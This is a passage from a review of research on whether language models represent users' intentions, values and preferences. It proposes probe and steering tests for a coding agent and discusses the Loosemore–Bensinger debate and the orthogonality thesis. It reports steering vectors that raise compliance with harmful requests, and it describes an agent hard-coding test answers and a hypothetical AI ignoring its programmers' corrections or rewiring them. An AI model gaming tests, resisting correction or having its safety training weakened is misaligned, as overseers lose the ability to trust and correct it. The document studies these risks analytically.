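The effect came mainly from units found with stories about beliefs and economic games. Stories about communicative intent, the most relevant for judging what a user is trying to do, did not produce the predicted effect. Switching off the belief units also made the models worse at tracking ordinary objects, which fits the findings of Sahin and colleagues. The models probably do share some mechanisms between these tasks, but those mechanisms may be for tracking things in general.

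### What a person is trying to do

Attempts to read intentions from activations have had uneven results. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) had one copy of Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B process a dialogue, transferred its activations to a second copy, and asked the second copy about the speakers' desires and intentions. In negotiations over food, water and firewood, using activations from the best layers, the second copy identified intentions correctly only 15% to 21% of the time and the items each speaker desired roughly 35% to 41% of the time.

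In dialogues about persuasion, the same method identified the right intention for about 90% of the people being persuaded but only about 44% of the persuaders. A single score for reading intentions would hide this difference. The 90% should also be compared with a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common intention, because people being persuaded may nearly all have the same few intentions.

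In one example from the study, a model correctly inferred that its partner wanted firewood but then offered water when given only a general instruction to negotiate. When the prompt told it to consider the partner's mental state, it made a suitable offer.

Most other tests of intention measure only behaviour. The agent often gets an incomplete request, and the test checks whether it works out what is missing. This is fair only if the agent can find out. *π-Bench* (2026) therefore calls a hidden intent recoverable when the request omits it but the agent can infer it from earlier sessions or files, or learn it by asking.

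Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a request had unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding irreversible damage. The models could discover these requirements by exploring a simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

A failure in such a test has several possible causes. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tests shopping agents on 662 tasks. Almost every model opened the user's profile, but the models often failed to use what it contained. GPT-5.4 asked the user something in every task, usually almost immediately, while Claude Opus asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks. The models that asked early did no better on hidden requirements.

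### Goals that users leave out

People often leave things out of their instructions because they are wrong about the situation. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from a current account and causes an overdraft.

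They built 500 planning problems of this kind, in which a user has several goals but states only some of them. The model received the stated goals, the true starting situation, the situation the user imagined, and the plan the user expected it to follow. It had to name all the user's goals.

Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem, and Gemma-4-26B found between 30% and 49%. Qwen found exactly the right hidden goals, with no extra ones, in 15% to 56% of cases, and Gemma did so in 8% to 32%. Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B failed to finish many of the problems.

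The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On package-delivery problems, Qwen found 66% of the hidden goals with one prompt and 48% with another that asked for the same thing in slightly different words.

None of the models asked a question without being told to, but they had been prompted to answer immediately. In a second experiment, the models could question another language model that knew the goals and played the user. The share of hidden goals that Gemma found in block-stacking problems rose from 33% to 66%, while the share that Qwen found in planetary rover problems fell from 75% to 70%. The simulated user sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information, so these changes are a poor measure of how well the models reason about intentions.

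### Users who change their minds

An intention can also change during a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) creates such conversations from existing tasks with known answers. Someone looking for a restaurant might add that they are vegan, change the location from New York to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Each conversation in the main test contains six changes, two of each kind, and ends with the original task, so the researchers can still check the answer automatically.

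The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the whole request came in one message, followed by the percentage solved when it developed over the conversation.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
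| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Switching tasks lowered scores the most in mathematics and database queries. In mathematics, GPT 5.5 still scored 96% when the user only added details and 97% when the user only revised them, but 87.5% when the user switched tasks.

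Tack and colleagues also tried to separate losing track of an intention from failing to act on it. After each message in the mathematics conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two additions and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. In another experiment, they restated the full current request to GPT 5.5 at every step of the database conversations. This raised its score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the request came in one message. Both problems therefore seem to contribute to the lower scores after switches.

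Newer models do better on some tasks but not others. In software repair, the score on requests that change rose from zero for GPT 5.1 to 62% for GPT 5.2 and 80% for GPT 5.5. But GPT 5.1 had often used up its allowance of tool calls, so part of the gain comes from working more efficiently. Across the three versions, web search improved steadily and database queries improved overall, but mathematics did not improve. Kimi K2.6 beat K2.5 on every score, though sometimes by only two points, which means little with 50 or 100 tasks.

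In mathematics, nine models from six companies, all nearly perfect on the original problems, lost oddly similar amounts, between 16 and 22 points. The models may share a weakness, but some of the generated conversations may also be ambiguous about which earlier details still apply. Testing people on the same conversations would show how high a score is possible. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table, so we can't tell from these scores how well they follow a changing request.

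### A test for the coding agent

These studies suggest a way to test whether the coding agent represents what the shop owner intends. The researcher needs two intentions that call for different programs, both of which pass the same three tests.

Suppose the owner has two copies of the shipping calculator, called Robin and Heron. One will go live on Monday and must follow the shop's table of rates. The owner will use the other on stage to demonstrate the testing software, and it must return the same three prices even if someone edits the table. A note in the project explains which copy is which. Robin is the live copy in half the sessions, and Heron is in the rest. In each session, the owner asks the agent to make the failing tests pass in one of the copies.

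The owner's intention depends on both the note and the request, just as Noor's view depended on both the statement and what she had seen. Each word appears equally often with both intentions, and the same request can accompany either one. To check which program the agent wrote, the researcher edits the rate table and reruns the program.

The researcher should then set a floor by training several text classifiers on the text of the sessions, without the agent's activations. The test sessions should use new names for the copies, because a flexible classifier could otherwise memorise the combinations. If the classifiers score well above 50%, the text contains a clue that the researcher missed. People should also read the sessions and judge what the owner wants, to estimate the ceiling.

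A probe that beats the floor might still be tracking only which copy the note describes as live. The researcher should test it on sessions that reveal the owner's intention in other ways, such as through an earlier message or a launch schedule. If the probe works only on sessions with notes, it probably hasn't detected a general representation of what the owner wants.

To test whether the agent uses the representation, the researcher can copy the relevant activations from a session about the live copy into one about the demonstration copy, keeping the request the same. If the agent uses the representation, it should now write a program that follows the rate table, and the reverse swap should make it write one with fixed prices. Testing both swaps is important because the results with Mistral show that an intervention can improve one kind of answer by making another worse. Swapping activations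 between two sessions with the same intention should change nothing. If swaps between different intentions also change nothing, the researcher may have edited the wrong part of the network.

These steps require access to the activations, but anyone who can run the agent can give it unfamiliar requests. The owner might reword the request, or announce halfway through that the other copy will go live instead. To test whether the agent relies on a stereotype, the researcher could include an owner who writes like a beginner but is responsible for a serious business. The researcher could also reuse the earlier example of a request for a deliberate mistake. The researcher should report the results for each kind of request separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

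The researcher should test the probe on the same requests. Suppose the owner moves the launch to the other copy, and the agent writes the right program but the probe still outputs the old answer. Then the probe is detecting a record of the original note, and the researcher has to look elsewhere for the intention.

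## Testing whether a model represents values and preferences

A coding agent could represent the fact that its user values honesty just as it represents that Paris is in France. This descriptive representation would help it predict the user, but wouldn't necessarily make it more likely to admit that a test still fails. That would take an evaluative representation, which tracks how favourable an option is to the agent in its current context and helps determine its choice. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with ice cream, which someone may represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative).

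A high probe score doesn't show whether the probe has found a representation of what people value or of what the model chooses. The two usually coincide because developers train assistants to favour what people approve of.

### Recognising a value in a story

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The training texts were short explanations of what a sentence about the value means, mixed with explanations of unrelated sentences. GPT-4o had scored every word for relevance to the value. They then applied the same probes to stories about events and to written reasoning about decisions. A story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it should score highly for curiosity, even though the word never appears.

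In all six models, the probe for the matching value responded more strongly than the probes for the other nine, so the probes can tell values apart. The result doesn't show how much the models add to the information already in the words, because a text classifier trained on GPT-4o's scores might also connect a hidden diary with curiosity. Such a classifier would provide a baseline for comparison.

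Steering the models towards a value made them more likely to judge an event relevant to it and to choose an action that matched it. Steering had no clear effect on their judgements of abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values serve as "stable anchors", but the design of their tests could also explain the difference. The models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages, whereas the researchers had removed from the concrete tests the events about which the models were nearly certain.

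The effect on choices is also ambiguous, because making equality more prominent in a model's activations could lead it to pick the option that involves equality without changing how it ranks outcomes in general.

### Value vectors

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values that people hold across cultures, such as benevolence, security and power. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for these values in language models. They had a model answer 26,334 questions from real chatbot conversations, both with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini marked which answers expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers averaged the answering model's activations over the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average over those that didn't. The result is a value vector, called "prompted"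 if the model had received the instruction and "intrinsic" if it hadn't.

Both kinds of vector changed how Qwen2.5-7B answered a standard questionnaire about values. In English, steering with the intrinsic vectors raised the score for the target value by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and steering with the prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. The English vectors also worked on translations of the questionnaire into Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

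The researchers then removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as its counterpart. Averaged over the five languages, the effect of the intrinsic vectors fell from 1.74 points to 0.47, while that of the prompted vectors fell only from 2.21 to 1.62. The prompted vectors evidently contain something the intrinsic ones lack, and much of it seems to be a readiness to follow instructions. When Han and colleagues averaged the difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors across all ten values and steered Qwen with the result, attempts to make it comply with one set of harmful requests succeeded 89% of the time, up from 27%. A researcher who built value vectors only from prompted answers could easily mistake this readiness for a value.

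Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, next to each other and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. The directions shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors form a similar arrangement, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for the theory's four broad groups of values. This is good evidence of descriptive knowledge. But like the maps of places, the circle could come from which words occur together in people's writing, and a model that represents it would not necessarily favour benevolence over power.

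### Which reply a person preferred

Values are general standards, and preferences are rankings of particular options. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a probe can identify, from a model's internal states, which of two chatbot replies a person chose. The pairs of replies came from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train its assistants. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small "looped" network that runs its layers four times for every piece of text.

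The paper's original version, from April 2026, reported that a small network using Ouro's activations picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time and a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. Kirin withdrew both figures in the November version, which explains what went wrong.

The small network had always seen the preferred reply first during testing, and it had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin repeated the test, the network scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. The linear probe's test set contained sign-reversed copies of its training examples. Each pair of replies had produced two examples, the difference between their activations and the same difference with its sign reversed, so a probe that had memorised one also got the other right. An intermediate correction then underestimated accuracy because it cut off the end of long conversations,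 where the two replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and they were counted as errors.

With all three problems fixed, the linear probe picks the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network picks it 64.9% of the time. Choosing the longer reply works 51.8% of the time, and a rule that combines the length of the replies with the overall size of their activations works 52.9% of the time. The linear probe closes 18% of the gap between the combined rule's accuracy and 100%. Perfect accuracy is probably impossible, though, because people disagree about such replies. If the highest possible accuracy were 75%, the probe would close 39% of the gap.

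A classifier that used the replies' wording might well set a higher baseline for the probe, and Kirin did not test whether steering along the probe's direction changes anything. Results from one small model are also weak evidence about what the leading models contain. Even with a better model, the probe would receive no information about who made each choice, so at best it could learn what the people who rated these replies tended to like.

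### When two values conflict

Suppose someone asks a model for a glowing review of a cousin's café and mentions that they haven't been there yet. Knowing that people value both honesty and helpfulness doesn't settle what to write. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote 379 requests of this kind, covering 16 conflicts among ten values. In most conditions, the model received an instruction about which value to put first. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then scored from 0 to 100 how well the reply preserved each of the two values. The difference between the scores measures which value the reply preserved better and by how much.

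Che and Wu tried to predict this difference from a "priority margin" in the model's activations. In its simplest form, the margin for values *i* and *j* is

margin = (λ*ᵢ* − λ*ⱼ*) × *z*

where *z* is the reading along a single axis that all the conflicts share, and each value has its own weight, λ. The weights let a researcher build a readout for a conflict without any labelled examples of it. If honesty's weight is 0.6 above helpfulness's and privacy's is 0.4 above it, then honesty's must be 0.2 above privacy's.

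The researchers scored each readout by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen reply that broke the priority rule above one that kept it. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five models, average scores on conflicts left out of training ranged from 0.69 to 0.81.

The readouts did better with some labelled examples of the target conflict. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, readouts taken before the model began its reply scored 0.79 to 0.88, while a simple word-count classifier given the request and the priority rule scored 0.68 to 0.70. On requests without a priority rule, the same readouts scored 0.73 to 0.79 and the classifier scored 0.47 to 0.54. So the activations contain information about the coming reply that word counts don't capture. When both had access to the whole reply, the classifier scored nearly as well as the readouts.

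Steering also worked, at least in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Moving from one end of the steering range to the other shifted the outcome by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions. A direction fitted to the target conflict itself shifted it by 59.0 points.

The method was weakest on conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. A direction fitted to one conflict also usually steered others. The shared axis may therefore represent something cruder than ten values, perhaps a general contrast between doing what the user asks and holding back. It is more than a tendency to refuse, because removing the refusal direction left most of the signal.

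These margins also measure what the model does, which can differ from what anyone wants it to do. Without steering or a priority rule, Qwen2.5-7B's replies favoured helpfulness over honesty by about 50 points, although the researchers' written principles put honesty first. Researchers study such tendencies directly by having the model choose between options.

### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent. They then looked for utilities, numbers that rank all 500 outcomes and explain the choices.

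In their model, the utility of an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. If a model prefers tea to coffee 84% of the time and coffee to water 84% of the time, the gaps add up to 2, and it should prefer tea to water 98% of the time. If it actually picks tea over water only half the time, no set of utilities will fit well. The quality of the fit therefore measures how coherent the choices are.

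Larger models' choices fit a utility function better. In the largest models, loops such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea occurred less than 1% of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

A ranking can be coherent even if few people would endorse it. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues say that it may deny this preference when asked directly. A model's description of what people value can therefore differ from the ranking implied by its own choices.

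A coherent ranking may also fail to govern behaviour outside the test. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of their held-out choices, but its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap".

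### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues used the same method to look for an evaluative representation. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task based on these choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the task's text, and the probe's direction is the preference vector.

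| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Same, on topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Gap between true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Harmful minus benign score under an evil persona | Changes sign | Shrinks towards zero |
| Change in probability of choosing a task when steered | 0.94 | 0.06 |

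The correlations alone prove little, because the text of a task largely reveals whether an assistant will like it. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe as a baseline, using the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises what a passage is about. The preference vector beat this baseline in both models, and by a wider margin on new topics.

A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. The researchers told the model that it adored or hated a subject such as cheese, and the probe's scores for tasks about that subject rose or fell with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest or aversion. The task matching that interest or aversion showed the largest change of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

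Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the scores change with the persona, the character that a prompt tells the model to play. They took 500 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic, and added replies that complied. Under Gemma's usual assistant persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the benign ones. When the prompt told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's difference stayed negative, going from −3.23 to −1.01. If the vector only represented whether a request is harmful, its scores should not reverse when the persona changes, so the reversal is good evidence that the vector tracks what the current persona favours.

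The difference reversed cleanly only in Gemma at the end of the filled-in reply. It shrank but did not reverse at the end of the request in Gemma, or at either point in Qwen. The text encoder also reversed its scores for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie, so a reversal can sometimes come from the text alone.

### Steering the model's choice

Gilg and colleagues then offered Gemma two tasks, adding the preference vector to the activations for one and subtracting it from the activations for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to about 0.99 with the strongest push in its favour. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Adding the preference vector to all the activations also weakened safety training, raising Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

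Yet deleting the vector from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, and deleting a random direction changed more of them. The vector can control the choice but doesn't seem necessary for it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the computation over many other directions. Steering barely worked in Qwen, although the probe read the utilities more accurately there than in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks and a simple method, so Qwen may still have an evaluative representation that other methods could steer.

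### One vector, several characters

The vector that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma's usual persona also predicted what six other personas preferred. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the usual assistant's, so a vector that tracked only the assistant's preferences would predict the evil persona's worse than guessing. The vector's predictions instead had a weak positive correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. For every other pairing of personas, the predictions also beat the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Steering with the vector shifted how often the personas chose a task from about 5% to 95% on average.

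Steering with the vector could make the evil persona choose a benign task despite its prompt, which suggests that the vector doesn't only measure how strongly the model obeys the persona prompt. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be sadistic, instead of prompting it, probes hardly transferred between the sadistic and usual versions (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes did transfer to characters that developers had trained into the model.

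The shared vector is only partly useful for monitoring a model's motives. A high score indicates that the current character favours a task, but not whether the task is kind or cruel. In open-ended conversation, steering in the positive direction made the evil persona more evil, while the usual assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale.

A probe can also pick up a different evaluative signal, such as how likely the model's current attempt is to succeed. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks this, using games in which the model had to guess a hidden rule from feedback of +1 or −1. Steering Qwen towards the low end of the direction made it abandon its approach to mathematics problems more often, and steering it towards the high end made it persist. But steering towards the high end on one option in a list did not make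 Qwen choose that option more often. In a coding agent, such a signal might be high while the agent hard-codes the answers to tests, if it is trying to pass them.

### People who differ from the average

Gilg and colleagues took their labels from the model's own choices, and Zhang, Han, Che and their colleagues mostly took theirs from other language models. Kirin's labels came from people, but without any information about those people. None of these experiments tests whether a model represents what a particular person wants, whether it does so equally well for minorities, or whether it can handle a choice that nobody has written about.

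Studies that ask models to answer surveys on people's behalf suggest that accurate averages can hide errors about how groups differ. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), the models' answers for different demographic groups looked accurate, but a baseline that predicted the same average for every group did at least as well in 157 of 164 comparisons. The models roughly reproduced what people answer but largely missed the differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) similarly found that models flatten or reverse differences in attitudes between groups, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

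Predictions for individuals are no better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple lookup of how people with the same demographic traits usually answer. None of the models beat the lookup on a US social survey, and they scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below it on questions from the World Values Survey.

Further training on people's preferences doesn't make a model equally accurate for every group. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that six models trained on people's political preferences all predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. The training data for these comparisons had a balanced number of people from each group, so unequal numbers can't fully explain the differences.

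A model's picture of one person's preferences may be inconsistent. If someone would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, they should pay $4 to swap the pen for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for such judgements about a described person and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

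All these studies measure what models output, but a model's activations may contain information about preferences that doesn't appear in its answers. Only a test that probes the activations for the preferences of known people can settle whether they do.

### A test with real shop owners

Suppose a researcher recruits several hundred owners of online shops, including enough members of small groups to score each group separately. One such group might be owners who close on Saturdays for religious reasons. Each owner describes their business and then makes 40 choices about jobs they might give an AI agent, such as whether to ship orders faster or keep the closing day free. Some choices should involve services that launched after the model's training ended, so the model can't have read what owners usually think of them.

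The researcher gives the model a description of an owner and a pair of options, then trains a probe on the model's activations to predict which option the owner would choose. The probe is tested on owners and kinds of choice that were not in its training data. Its score should beat the best of three baselines: the most common answer overall, the most common answer in the owner's group, and a prediction from a text encoder that reads the same description.

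To estimate the ceiling, the owners answer again two weeks later. If an owner independently picks their usual option with probability *p* each time, the two answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 68% would mean that *p* is 0.8, so the best possible predictor would be right 80% of the time. With a floor of 62%, a probe that scored 71% would be halfway from the floor to the ceiling.

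The researcher should calculate this share for each group. If the probe is right 74% of the time for the 90% of owners who open on Saturdays and 52% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 71.8%, which hides how poorly it does on the minority. Even a perfect score would only show that the probe identifies the owners' choices, and the cake example showed that choices aren't enough to determine preferences. Asking the owners which choices they regret would help identify their preferences.

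To separate the descriptive from the evaluative, the researcher also needs to measure the model's own utilities for the same options, without mentioning any owner. The probe can then be tested on cases where the two conflict, with the model favouring faster dispatch and the owner wanting Saturdays free. If the probe's answers follow the model's ranking in these cases, it has found the model's preferences rather than the owner's. If they follow the owner's, the researcher can steer along the probe's direction and ask the model what the owner would choose and which option it would pick itself. If the representation is descriptive, steering should change the first answer. If the second answer changes as well, the researcher should repeat the test with an instruction to ignore the owner's wishes, because a model that was only doing as it was told would then go back to its own ranking.

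## Why knowing what people want does not imply wanting it

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a shop owner would keep Saturdays free, then picks faster dispatch when a researcher asks which option it would choose itself. The two answers are consistent, because the first is about the owner's choice and the second is about the model's own. Some people still expect the gap between what models choose and what they predict people would choose to close as AI systems become more capable, because a system that understood people well enough would know what they were asking of it. Others reply that it could know this and still do something else. Two writers debated this at length in 2013, years before there were capable language models to ask.

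### The dopamine drip

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, replied in an essay called *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else, and so could hardly threaten humanity. It might send a million amps through its own circuits or point a weapon the wrong way.

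Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, illustrates the argument with programmers who give an AI harder and harder requests. The AI puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet, and then explains that "a spring day" can't replace "a summer's day" in the first line because the line wouldn't scan. Each request requires more knowledge of what the programmers have in mind. An AI that could ignore as much context as the dopamine plan requires would have written a sonnet when asked to move a block, and it would have failed its tests long before it became powerful.

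Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, replied in September 2013 with *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. He assumes the AI was smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody had built it to hate him. The remaining possibility is that it understood what he meant but didn't care about it.

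His argument depends on the order of events. Programmers write the first version of the AI when they understand human values poorly and the AI understands them even less. The AI then improves itself until it understands people better than they understand themselves. But the programmers' original criteria still determine how it uses this understanding, and the AI uses the same criteria to judge any proposal to change them.

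Bensinger argues that programmers who want an AI to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out must still express "the right values" in code before it can interpret the phrase. Any mistake in that code will affect which values the AI later adopts. He accepts that an AI could care about its programmers' true intentions. If they knew how to write the code for that, they would have solved the problem, but the AI's future understanding can't help them write it.

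The shop owner's coding agent would be in the same position if it were built to select whichever program passes the most tests. A more capable version would understand the owner better, but would use that understanding only to guess what the tests check.

### Loosemore's complaint

Loosemore protested that Bensinger had answered an argument he had never made, that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous. His objection was that the AI in these stories is inconsistent. It has the goal of making people happy and can describe happiness in terms that everyone accepts, yet it carries out a plan that every person on the planet says would *not* make them happy. Loosemore thought the people telling these stories had to explain why an AI that tolerates such a large contradiction would be coherent elsewhere, and reason brilliantly when people try to switch it off.

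Another participant replied that the AI was coherently pursuing a goal, Z, that differs from happiness as people understand it. On this account, the drip achieves Z very well, and the only mistake was calling Z "happiness". Loosemore objected that this changed the story, because the AI he was discussing sincerely tries to make people happy.

Loosemore had grounds for reading the stories that way. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In that text, a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" might rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. A machine that was benevolent and understood people would not do this. The word "successfully" is therefore wrong, because the story makes sense only if the designers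 failed to make the machine benevolent.

I think Loosemore and Bensinger were both right, but about different questions. Loosemore was asking what an AI would do if it aimed at human happiness as people understand it, and Bensinger was asking how an AI would come to have that aim.

Loosemore's 2014 paper makes a stronger claim, but its main argument fails. He blames the strange behaviour on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that an AI can't question its own reasoning after reaching a conclusion. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers told it that the drip plan came from a design error, it could ignore them only by denying what it knew about its fallibility. He expects such an AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

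A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of this argument, points out that the AI doesn't need to be certain of anything. It can listen to the programmers and correctly conclude that they never wanted a drip and now think its goal is a mistake. "It just won't care", because nobody gave it the goal of doing what they intended. Since the AI is fallible, it has reason to recheck whether the drip achieves its goal, but that doesn't give it a reason to abandon the goal.

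Loosemore's idea of "checking code" is more useful. This code would compare the AI's motivation with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had liked a similar idea but warned that an AI with the goal of maximising the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with people would rewire them before asking.

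If an AI needs its programmers' approval for every plan, it also needs their approval to rewire them, and they would refuse. But if its goal is to produce satisfied programmers, rewiring them achieves that goal. Similarly, a coding agent that must show the owner every change before making it is controlled differently from one that is rewarded whenever the owner clicks "approve".

### Two identical lists

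Philosophers describe the difference between knowing and wanting as a difference in direction of fit. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both lists include butter and the man actually bought margarine. The man's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in his list, which he can simply correct.

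A belief should match the world, like the detective's list, while a person with a desire tries to make the world match it, as the shopper does with his list. Descriptive and evaluative representations differ in the same way. An agent's activations may contain the information that the owner wants correct prices, just as the detective's list contains butter. When a price turns out to be wrong, that information needs no correction, because the owner still wants correct prices. For the agent to fix the price, something in the agent has to work like the shopper's list.

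David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Believing there is beer in the fridge leads you to go to the kitchen only if you want a beer. On this Humean view, every action needs both a belief and a desire, and no belief logically requires a particular desire. Critics reply that believing a friend is in trouble seems to be enough to make people act. Humeans answer that these people already wanted their friends to be safe. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle this, because Humeans can always suppose that the person already had a relevant desire.

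Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and it left people with desires for sex, company and sweet food, which used to have that effect. Biologists understand this process in detail, and many of them still use contraception. Learning where a desire came from doesn't replace it with a desire for descendants. In the same way, an AI might learn exactly what its developers were trying to achieve and still pursue whatever aims its training produced.

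The example of human evolution proves that an intelligent creature can understand a goal without wanting it, but it is a poor guide to how often this will happen in AI. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success, so selection could not have given them a desire that depended on that concept. A language model has already learned a great deal about what people want when developers begin training it as an assistant, and the training can use that learning. Developers can also notice a bad result and change the training.

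### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the separation of knowledge and motivation in the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

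A chess program shows, in a narrow case, how the same knowledge can be used for opposite goals. The program normally scores positions by how good they are for its own side, then searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search will find losing moves just as skillfully.

One objection to Bostrom's argument is that it relies too heavily on the definition of intelligence, because reasoning about means may require wanting some end. Even so, that end could be almost anything. A better objection is that some truths, such as moral ones, might motivate anyone who grasps them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent agent could not remain indifferent to them, and many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows would be impossible.

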